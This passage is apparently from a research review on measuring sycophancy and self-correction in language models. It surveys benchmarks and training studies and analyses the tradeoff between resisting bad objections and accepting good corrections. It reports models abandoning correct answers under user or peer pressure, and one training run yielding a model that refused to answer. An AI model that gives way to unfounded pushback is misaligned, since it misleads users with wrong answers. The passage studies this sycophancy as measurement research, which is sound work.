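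Selective evidence is harder to detect. Suppose a drug company has run many trials and shows a reviewer only five, all favourable. She believes a favourable result is twice as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and she doesn't know that the company chose which trials to show. Her confidence that the drug works rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Each step is consistent with her own probabilities, so Atwell and colleagues' method would find no error, even if the drug is useless. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge was safer because she knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation.

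Whether the reviewer's change was warranted depends on whether she should have suspected that the evidence had been selected, and we can't settle that with a formula. Scoring outcomes over many drugs would reveal the problem without requiring an answer to that question. This is a strong reason to use outcomes when testing debate or persuasion, where the people choosing the evidence are trying to win.

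Without outcomes, the result depends on when beliefs are measured. If the researcher records only the 50% and the 97%, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.22, and the reviewer passes. If the researcher also records the four beliefs in between, her movement is only 0.06 for the same fall in uncertainty. One such record proves nothing, but the same steady climb across many drugs would show that she could have predicted the direction in which her beliefs moved. An experimenter who suspects that someone is selecting the evidence should ask for a probability after each argument and include some questions whose answers are known.

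## Testing whether a model gives way under pushback

Most tests of how models respond to pushback use questions with known answers, so their designers can tell whether a model that changed its answer corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. Some counted only the abandoned right answers, while others added both kinds of change together and called the total sycophancy. Several recent tests push models towards right answers as well as wrong ones and compare the results.

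### The "Are you sure?" tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had a user challenge answers that a model had just given. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), which reuses the test, describes it as measuring whether a model reverses a correct answer when the user writes, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Scored this way, the test gives a loss rate and needs no separate accuracy figure, because a model that abandons 30% of its right answers falls from 100% to 70% on those questions. But it doesn't show how the model would respond to the same pushback on a wrong answer, so it can't distinguish a model that checks its work and stands by it from one that never changes its mind.

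Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues published the FlipFlop experiment in the same year. Gupta and colleagues report that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, across ten models and seven classification tasks. That figure includes changes that made answers better as well as changes that made them worse. The experiment also measured accuracy, and the paper's title includes the words "performance drops", so harmful changes must have outnumbered helpful ones. Gupta and colleagues quote the 46% but not the fall in accuracy.

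### Progressive and regressive sycophancy

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) ask models mathematical and medical questions and then dispute their answers. The weakest rebuttal is a bare contradiction, and the stronger ones add a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a made-up citation. They call a change from a wrong answer to the right one "progressive sycophancy" and a change from the right answer to a wrong one "regressive sycophancy".

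SycEval's overall rate counts both progressive changes, which leave the model with the right answer, and regressive changes, which leave it with a wrong one. *PARROT* (2025), another sycophancy test, reports that SycEval's rate was near 58% and that most of the changes were progressive.

A combined rate also depends on how many questions the model got right at first. Gupta and colleagues tried SycEval's mildest objection on multiple-choice questions, both with and without a suggested answer. The suggested answer was wrong if the model had been right, and right if the model had been wrong. Each model started with 42 right answers and 40 wrong ones.

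| Model and objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no answer named | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, answer named | 43.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, no answer named | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer named | 1.0% | 42.4% |

When the user named an answer, Qwen3-4B corrected three times as many mistakes and abandoned no more right answers than before. Counted together, these changes mean that it sided with the user about 14 percentage points more often, which could be mistaken for more sycophancy. For Qwen2.5-3B, the combined rate of siding with the user would vary with the difficulty of the test. Based on the rates in the table, when the user names an answer, it would side with the user 47% of the time if nine in ten of its first answers were right, and 74% if only one in ten were.

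Grading errors can make it look as if a model changed its answer when it didn't. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) ran SycEval's strongest rebuttal on 400 questions with GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-4o graded the answers and found 46 changes from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers and found 21 and 19. The change rate was 23% with GPT-4o and 10% with Gemini, but with either grader, accuracy hardly changed after the rebuttal.

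The researchers then examined 20 of Gemini's 40 changes by hand. Nine were valid corrections. In the other 11, Gemini had misjudged a reply in which the model kept its correct answer. Seven of those replies opened with a brief concession, such as "You are partly right", before rejecting the user's claim. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a similar problem in tests of social sycophancy. Rewriting a reply in a more receptive tone raised its sycophancy score, even though the verdict almost always stayed the same.

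Those 11 misjudged replies must be among the 19 apparent changes from right to wrong, which leaves at most eight real ones. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the model changed a correct answer in the 20 remaining cases, so the true number of harmful changes is unclear.

### When the user is right for no good reason

If a model gives the wrong dose for a drug, then switches to the right one after the user supports it with an invented citation, SycEval would count this as progressive sycophancy. The switch is arguably still a fault. An invented citation is not evidence, so the answer improved only because this user happened to be right, and the next invented citation may support a dangerous dose.

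However, the rebuttal may only have prompted the model to recheck its answer. When Huang and Zhang challenged models on arithmetic, one model reworked the problems and corrected itself. A correction that comes from reworking the problem is justified even if the objection was poor. The model also can't always tell that a citation is invented, and if users who cite sources are right more often than those who don't, it is reasonable for the model to shift somewhat towards their view.

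A single correction can't show whether the model recognized a good objection or simply gave way. Testing the same rebuttal on right answers is more informative. If the model abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones, it probably isn't distinguishing good objections from bad ones, and its corrections deserve little credit. SycEval rightly records progressive changes (from wrong to right), but adding them to regressive changes (from right to wrong) hides this comparison.

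A higher correction rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model checked anything. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, and suggests that they were less confident in those answers. A model could therefore correct more answers than it makes wrong simply by giving way whenever it is unsure.

Some harmful changes are also easier to excuse when the model was unsure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always held on to well-established facts. On puzzles, they adopted the user's answer more often when refuting it required more clues. The paper concludes that much of this increase occurred because the models couldn't check the user's claim, not because they abandoned an answer they knew. A model that can't check a claim would do better to say so, but many tests make it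 choose an answer.

### Counting flips over a conversation

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, in which a user pressures the model for five rounds. In one setting, the model has to defend a position in a debate while the user repeats the same general disagreement each round. The other two settings involve stereotypes and false assumptions. GPT-4o labels each reply as supporting the model's position, opposing it or being neutral.

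The test has two measures. "Turn of flip" is the round in which the model first abandons its position, and "number of flips" is how many times it changes sides. If a model holds firm for two rounds, gives way in the third, recovers in the fourth and gives way again in the fifth, both measures are 3.

Unlike a test with a single challenge, SYCON-Bench can show how long a model keeps its position under pushback. But the user never offers a good reason to change, so a model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score.

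In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested this scoring on cases where the user does have a good reason. Their benchmark, FIGS, has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the model's replies. In 55 of these scenarios, the user supplies valid new evidence partway through, and the model should revise its position if the evidence calls for it. They ran these 55 with GPT-5.6-Luna and applied SYCON-Bench's judging prompt and counting rules.

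| SYCON-Bench scoring | Passed by the FIGS judge | Failed by the FIGS judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 14 | 11 |
| No flip | 21 | 9 |

SYCON-Bench's scoring recorded a flip in 25 of the 55 conversations. The FIGS judge, a language model that reads the whole conversation, passed 14 of them. It failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the change of position, so it didn't treat any of the 25 flips as a fault in itself. SYCON-Bench's scoring missed nine conversations in which, according to the FIGS judge, the model accommodated the user too much without changing sides.

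The researchers give two caveats. SYCON-Bench gives the model a position to defend, but these scenarios don't, so the researchers used Luna's first answer as its position. They also applied SYCON-Bench's judge to conversations it wasn't built for. They don't claim that flips are a poor measure of persistence, that SYCON-Bench ranks models wrongly, or that their own judge is always right.

The 55 scenarios are also a loose test of updating, because in most of the 21 conversations that passed without a flip, Luna's first answer was already correct and it had nothing to revise when the new evidence came. The check used only one model. It shows that a flip count can penalise good behaviour, but 25 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often this happens in SYCON-Bench, where users never supply such evidence.

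FIGS's main results cover eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, the models gave way to pressure that offered no new reasons in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average. The judge never recorded a model failing to update when new evidence justified updating. Current models may be good at accepting valid evidence, or the evidence in these scenarios may have been too obvious to resist. Because no such failures were recorded, the results can't show which model resists valid evidence most.

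### Pushing models in both directions

Other tests measure stubbornness more directly by giving models corrections as well as misleading arguments. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* (2026) uses doubt, appeals to authority and explicit wrong suggestions. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, it tests whether a model corrects the user only when it should, and reports this along with how often the model gives in. Huang and Zhang say it covers seven models and twelve pressure conditions, and cite it as evidence that rankings change with the style of pressure.

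#### Three rounds of persuasion

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD. Over three rounds, the user argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The messages appealed to evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotions, or repeated the claim. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again and left that exchange out of the conversation history. These are the results for eight models after three rounds, on multiple-choice questions from professional subjects.

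| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8% | 85.0% | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73.3% | 88.0% | 14.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 83.1% | 94.5% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 97.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2% | 98.3% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.1 |

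The models that best resisted misleading arguments were mostly the worst at accepting corrections. A test that used only misleading arguments would rank Qwen2-7B above GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini abandoned its right answers about 4 percentage points more often than Qwen2-7B, but it corrected its wrong ones 11 points more often, so it scores higher if both kinds of change count equally. GPT-4o ranks first by either standard, although it rejected about one correction in seven.

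According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o reaches only 27.32% accuracy under sustained misleading persuasion. That is a percentage of all the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong before any persuasion. Its initial accuracy was 55.85%, so misleading persuasion cut its number of right answers by about half. Corrective persuasion raised its accuracy from the same starting point to 93.52%.

#### How often the user has to be right

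Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models two-option questions and told them that experts or a majority favoured one answer, without saying why. Their "harmful compliance rate" is the loss rate when the user favours the wrong answer, and their "beneficial compliance rate" is the correction rate when the user favours the right one. They divide the beneficial rate by the harmful rate to get "compliance asymmetry", which is above 1 if the model accepts corrections more readily than mistakes.

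On factual questions, GPT-4o abandoned 6.4% of its right answers and corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones, a ratio of corrections to abandonments of about 3.3. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B abandoned 26.6% and 29.3% of their right answers, the fourth and fifth lowest rates among the nine models, but they had the two worst ratios because they corrected only 22.3% and 21.7% of their wrong answers. GPT-4o mini abandoned more of its right answers than either, 33.4%, but it also corrected 48.3% of its wrong ones.

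These rates show how often a user has to be right for the pushback to help. The break-even condition for accuracy applies here to the disputed answers alone, so the share of objections that must concern wrong answers is:

break-even share = loss rate / (loss rate + correction rate)

A user will improve GPT-4o's answers if more than about 23% of their objections are right (6.4/(6.4 + 20.9)). The threshold is 41% for GPT-4o mini and 57% for Qwen3-14B.

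If a user disputed every answer, all nine models would become less accurate on the factual questions. GPT-4o initially answered 84.7% of them correctly, so only 15.3% of the objections would be justified. Per hundred questions, it would change 5.4 right answers to wrong ones and correct 3.2 wrong ones.

On moral questions, the models abandoned 37.1% of their "right" answers and corrected 36.8% of their "wrong" ones on average. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are blind to the direction of pressure when they make moral judgments. This goes further than the evidence, because the models' first answers matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers don't differ in kind, so it should give way equally often on both.

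Kim and Flanigan have better evidence that models hold moral verdicts less firmly than factual ones. Even when models started out highly confident, they abandoned 41.2% of their moral answers that matched the labels, compared with 19.3% of their correct factual answers. This comparison measures how easily the models changed their answers, but doesn't show whether they can tell good pressure from bad.

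#### Following a group

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, replaced the user with six simulated peers who stated answers without reasons. In the mixed group, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the unanimous groups, all six chose either the right answer or the same wrong one. Four models answered 2,500 questions before and after seeing the peers' answers.

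| Model | All answers changed, mixed group | Right answers abandoned, mixed group | Wrong answers corrected, mixed group | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.2% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 4.1% | 55.6% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 17.8% | 44.0% | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 51.7% | 24.4% | 61.3% | 39.9% |

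With the mixed group, Gemma changed the fewest answers, so it would look like the firmest model if we only counted changes. Qwen changed more than twice as many, yet it abandoned fewer right answers and corrected far more wrong ones. But when the peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned nearly all of its right ones. It probably did well with the mixed group because it followed the most popular answer, which the researchers had made the right one. Scoring both directions can therefore overrate a model that follows the majority, unless the test includes majorities that are wrong.

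The title's claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct rests on a comparison with the mixed group. Unanimously wrong peers raised the loss rate by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimously right peers raised the correction rate by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the mixed group already favoured the right answer, so a unanimously right group had less room to raise the correction rate. The gap is much smaller when the two unanimous groups are compared directly (62.9% against 51.5%), and Qwen shows no such gap. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which could make its mistakes harder to correct.

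In a control, all six peers said they were unsure. Llama changed 44.0% of its answers, more than it changed with the mixed group. Many of its changes therefore did not depend on which answer the peers preferred.

#### Checking that the figures agree

When a paper reports both directions and accuracy, readers can check them against each other. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and then a user claimed the opposite of each model's answer. The paper calls this "false pressure", but there were only two options, so the user was right whenever the model's first answer was wrong. The models started at about 60% accuracy, so this happened about 40% of the time.

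The paper reports harmful changes in 19.4% of cases and helpful ones in 6.1%, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but it reports a fall of only 6.3 points. The baseline comes from a separate run, which would explain the difference only if the first answers were about 7 points more accurate in the challenged conversations than in the baseline run. The models evidently became less accurate, but the claim that harmful changes were three times as common as helpful ones is doubtful.

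### Claims that rest on one direction

The SYCON-Bench paper reports that larger models reduce sycophancy by up to 81.4%, and models optimised for reasoning by up to 21.6%. Both figures come from conversations in which the user never gives a good reason to change, so they are evidence that these models hold their positions better when pressed without good reason. They don't show that the models are better at judging objections, since a model that takes longer to give in to repetition might also take longer to accept proof that it is wrong.

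Tan and colleagues warn that newer open models are increasingly sycophantic, meaning that they accept misleading arguments more often. In their results, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 22 points more of its right answers than Qwen2-7B did, but it also corrected 13 points more of its wrong ones. The newer Mistral and Llama models also changed more in both directions. The gap between the correction and abandonment rates shrank in all three families, so the newer models did become less selective. For Llama, the gap was already tiny and shrank by only about 1 point.

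Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through the training of three open models. They conclude that most of it is already present before developers train the models on human preferences. For their SycEval results, they used only the regressive rate, reasoning that progressive changes are not clearly errors. That justifies excluding progressive changes from a fault score, but not from the analysis. One model, SmolLM3, abandoned 53.4% of its right answers before preference training and 42.6% at the end. The regressive rate alone doesn't show whether it became better at rejecting bad objections or less willing to change any answer. The study's other two tests measure agreement with users' opinions and social behaviour such as excessive validation, so its overall conclusion doesn't depend on SycEval alone.

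## Checking whether a firmer model is a better judge

A lower loss rate alone doesn't show better judgment. A developer who trains or instructs a model to keep its answers under pushback also has to check whether it still accepts good corrections and, if it accepts fewer, whether the lower loss rate makes up for that.

### Six ways to make a model hold firm

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran this check on 23 models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading that four other AI assistants all favoured a different answer. The researchers scripted the assistants to favour a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and the right answer if it was wrong. "Resistance" is the share of right answers a model kept, or 100% minus its loss rate, and "receptivity"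 is its correction rate.

They then tried six changes to the prompt. The table shows their average effects in percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Without the changes, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers and corrected 59.6% of their wrong ones.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate (one peer gives a second wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 |
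| Question Distillation (focus on the question, not on how peers put their answers) | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona (you are a confident, independent expert) | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection (reconsider the question on its own merits) | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration (change only for a specific reason) | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first (work through the question step by step) | +2.6 | +2.2 |

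Reflection was the strongest of the four methods from earlier papers, but it lost nearly two points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gained. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this tradeoff, but it did no better. Their explanation is that the model can't tell a confident peer who is wrong from one who is right, so an instruction can only change how much the model relies on its own answer.

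They describe the first five methods as points on a single line, along which a developer can only trade receptivity for resistance or the reverse. This is slightly too simple, because Question Distillation sits about 2 points above their fitted line and lost only 1.1 points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gained. The margins of error are wide enough that some of that advantage could be chance, but a developer choosing an instruction should compare these ratios before assuming that they are all the same.

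Information helped more than firmness did. When four peers gave the same wrong answer, models adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had previously got right. This fell to 15.3% when one of the four gave the right answer instead. Devil's Advocate also breaks the group's agreement, but it hardly helped when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer.

### When the trade pays

Whether Reflection improves accuracy depends on the disagreements the model meets. Let *R* be the number of times its right answer meets a unanimous wrong group, and *W* the number of times its wrong answer meets a unanimous right one. Then:

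change in right answers = 0.079R − 0.153W

This is positive only if *R* is more than about 1.9 times *W* (0.153/0.079). With 100 disagreements of each kind, Reflection saves about 8 right answers and loses about 15 corrections. If *R* is 300 and *W* is 100, it saves about 24 and still loses 15. The 1.9 figure is uncertain, and combining the extreme ends of the two 95% intervals gives a range of 1.0 to 4.2. It also depends on treating both errors as equally bad. If abandoning a right answer is twice as bad as missing a correction, the break-even ratio falls to about 1.

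A ratio of 1.9 is hard to reach. If the model and the group are equally accurate over a set of questions, the ratio is only 1 to 1, and Reflection does harm. This is because the questions both get right count toward both totals, so the model must be right alone exactly as often as the group is. Reflection helps only if the model is clearly more accurate than the group. For example, suppose the model gets 80 questions right out of 100, the group gets 70, and both are right on 60. The model is then right alone on 20 and the group on 10, a ratio of 2 to 1, and Reflection only just breaks even.

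Hussain and Nielbo do not estimate this ratio for any system in use. Their scripted peers always disagree with the model, so in their experiment the ratio is the model's right answers divided by its wrong ones. The ratio is roughly 3 to 1 on MMLU, where Reflection would help overall. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models got only 36.9% right, so the ratio is 0.6 to 1 and Reflection would do harm.

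Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) provide weak evidence about less scripted disagreements in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions, and the debates produced more examples where a model needed to resist than where it needed to accept. But they told the models to play persuasive, stubborn or agreeable roles, so the balance may differ in ordinary use. A developer can estimate that balance directly by sampling logged disagreements, looking up the right answers and counting the two kinds of cases.

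### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of the right answers that models abandon were lucky guesses, because guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that luck could account for about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. On GPQA, the models got 63.1% of the questions wrong. Pure guessing produces one lucky answer for every three wrong ones, so up to 21% of all answers could be lucky, which is 57% of the 36.9% that were right.

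To remove these guesses, they kept only the right answers that a model had also held on to against a single wrong peer. This lowered the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer against four wrong peers from 22.8% to 14.7% on MMLU, and from 54.8% to 34.4% on GPQA. Among the excluded answers, the rates were 73.4% on MMLU and 84.0% on GPQA.

This filter probably removes too much. It keeps only answers that have already withstood some pressure, so it also discards answers a model knew but gave up easily. The corrected rates therefore probably understate how often models abandon what they know. Asking each question several times with no peers present would be a cleaner way to find the guesses. None of this changes the break-even calculation, because a lucky right answer adds as much to accuracy as any other.

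### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both average resistance and average receptivity, although neither gain on MMLU as a whole was large enough to rule out chance. Hussain and Nielbo then split the 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mostly depend on recall. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in the first group, while neither changed reliably in the second. On GPQA, where the models seldom completed a correct derivation, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0, much as the other methods did.

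They made the split after noticing the pattern, which usually calls for suspicion. But someone who knew only the written rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the result held in each half of the subject list.

Another problem is that the models gave their first answers without any reasoning. A model that then works through a problem may correct its mistake whatever its peers say, and the experiment had no condition in which models reasoned without peers. The gain of 9.6 points could therefore include many corrections that the peers did not influence. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants right answers. But while the experiment shows that reasoning helps models solve problems under pressure, it doesn't show that reasoning makes them better at weighing others' claims.

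### Training against pressure

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports tests of four small models on four question sets. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. In some pairs, the better reply kept a right answer when the user objected without evidence, and in others it corrected a wrong answer after the model read evidence. They trained each model on the first kind of pair alone, on the second alone, and on both together.

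The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, and EX-FEVER, a set of claims to be judged true or false. The same evidence text appeared either as a reference note or as the user's opinion.

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, reference note | Wrong answers corrected, user's opinion |
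|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | For updating | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | For updating | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

On PopQA, training for both resistance and updating clearly succeeded. On EX-FEVER, training against pressure alone would have passed a test that used only bad objections, because the share of right answers the model abandoned fell by 33 points. But the model also stopped making about half of all possible corrections, and its accuracy before any objection fell by 7.1 points. Adding the updating examples repaired most of this damage.

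The researchers emphasise that the trade-off can survive even joint training, and they found one in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The other nine improved without a loss on any of the three measures, which is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. The count also weights small and large losses equally. Gemma-3-4B's result on EX-FEVER counts as a trade-off because one correction rate fell by half a point, even though the share of right answers the model abandoned fell by 15.4 points. The hardest case was Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave way to pressure before training. Training it to resist pressure made it abandon more right answers on all four question sets.

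### Can a developer remove one behaviour and keep the other?

Shapira and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because giving way to a user and accepting a good correction are largely the same behaviour. They tested four recent models by adding a claim to a multiple-choice question and varying who made it. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When a credible source and the user gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

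They also tested whether models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. A model that was only flattering the user should have stopped when the user couldn't see the answer, but the user's false belief had about the same effect both times. In a separate task, they checked that models understood who would see the answer.

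The comparison most relevant to firmness paired false claims with questions that models had initially got right, and true claims with an equal number of questions they had got wrong.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 followed the user far less often than Sonnet 5 did, so it would look far better on a test that recorded only that rate. But it was also far less likely to follow a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, and its rates of following the two differed by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

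These figures still don't show which model is the better judge. They combine helpful and harmful changes, and because half of the claims were false, a model that followed every claim would finish with the same accuracy as one that followed none. Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its first answers, which would give it a reason to need more persuading. To account for differences in confidence, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself, with and without instructions that warned only about deferring to the user. With the instructions, the models became less willing to follow credible sources as well as users. The two declines correlated at 0.87 across the four recent models.

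#### Evidence from inside the models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the cause in two small models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to contribute to giving way to unsupported user claims, and set them to zero. Llama-3.1-8B then gave way to pushback on 48.6% of questions, down from 84.7%, and the models' general abilities stayed largely intact. Removing 1,000 other weights of similar size had no effect.

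The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. In Llama, the operation reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. Average movement towards a reliable source's correct answer, measured in log-odds, shrank by 53%, while average movement towards a user's wrong answer shrank by 35%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the operation reduced sycophancy more, and the corresponding figures were 25% and 42%.

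When the researchers chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70–85% of them, so the overlap of a third is substantial but well short of complete. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports similar evidence. In its four models, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most strongly linked to giving way on one question set were also among the 50 most strongly linked to accepting evidence.

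This explains why crude fixes tend to damage both behaviours. But training on both kinds of example improved both in many cases, so it doesn't show that the two are inseparable.

### Training for both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had already tried to teach models when to resist persuasion and when to accept it. They let their trivia debates branch and scored each reply by how many right answers it contained or led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples that called for resisting and for accepting. Tan and colleagues used a similar mixture in their DuET-PD study, with replies written by GPT-4o mini. Both groups also trained a version only to resist.

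| Model and questions | Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, trivia | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-7B, trivia | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, professional knowledge | None | 3.4% | 98.7% |
| | Resist only | 93.4% | 14.4% |
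| | Balanced | 26.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | None | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| | Resist only | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| | Balanced | 86.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training made the 70B model better at both resisting wrong objections and accepting right ones. In the other three cases, the model accepted fewer right objections, but this loss was much smaller relative to the gain than it was with Reflection. Mistral gained 27.7 points in resisting wrong objections and lost 6.4 in accepting right ones, so the training is a net improvement even if the model's right answers meet wrong objections only a quarter as often as its wrong answers meet right ones.

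Tan and colleagues state in their abstract that their method improves both robustness and receptiveness, but the correction rate fell on both of their question sets. Training did raise the model's accuracy on safety questions after users argued for the right answers, from 92.1% to 96.7%, but this was because the trained model got more of those questions right before anyone argued with it.

Balanced training isn't always the better choice. On the professional questions, the model trained only to resist objections finishes with more right answers than the balanced model when wrong objections to right answers outnumber right objections to wrong answers by more than 1.1 to 1. On the safety questions, that ratio has to exceed about 5 to 1. A developer who expects mostly hostile users might therefore choose the model trained only to resist, if it is as accurate as the balanced model before users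 object.

A firmer model may not be a better judge. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the untrained 70B model whether it was sure, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only version's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it was low to begin with, partly because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer. The balanced version's accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

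They also examined how a balanced 8B model decided when to change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time, and how confident the other speaker sounded made no reliable difference. This is a sensible way to decide, but it works only where the model can recognise the right answer. It may work better on trivia questions than on subjects the model knows little about.

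Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested the related skill of following a good plan for a task while ignoring a bad one. Using only misleading plans, they trained two small models first to imitate correct solutions, then with rewards for successful results. On 30 competition maths problems, imitation raised one model's score with bad plans from 46.7% to 66.7%, but lowered its score with good plans from 80.0% to 70.0%. After the reward stage, it scored 56.7% with bad plans and 80.0% with good ones, which is only three more problems solved with bad plans than before training, and no change with good ones.

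The other model worked on simulated online shopping. Its score with bad plans doubled from 15.4% to 30.8%, while its score with good plans fell slightly from 35.6% to 34.8%. It also scored 6.8 points higher with no plan, so some of its resistance to bad plans may come from better shopping skills rather than better judgment of plans.

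## Measuring self-correction and critique

In self-correction, a model decides whether to change its answer without anyone having disputed it. A critic adds a written critique, so a researcher can count the reported flaws as well as the revisions that follow.

### How the early gains disappeared

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) pointed out that two methods published earlier that year, RCI and Reflexion, used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Both methods had seemed to show that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. RCI raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by about 15 points on CommonsenseQA. The researchers then ran GPT-3.5 for up to two rounds of revision, with and without using the answer key to decide when to stop.

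| Questions | First answers right | After revision, using the key | After revision, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

Most of the CommonsenseQA gain requires no skill at finding mistakes. Each question has five options, so a program that used the answer key to identify wrong answers and replaced each with a random untried option would fix half of them in two rounds and reach about 88% accuracy. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

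The researchers found a different problem in Self-Refine, another 2023 method. One of its tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the passage had to include all of them, but the feedback step asked for the missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first attempt included 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%.

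Each revision takes at least one more response, which the model could have used for a fresh attempt instead. When three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revised one another's GSM8K answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses in total. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Training a model to revise

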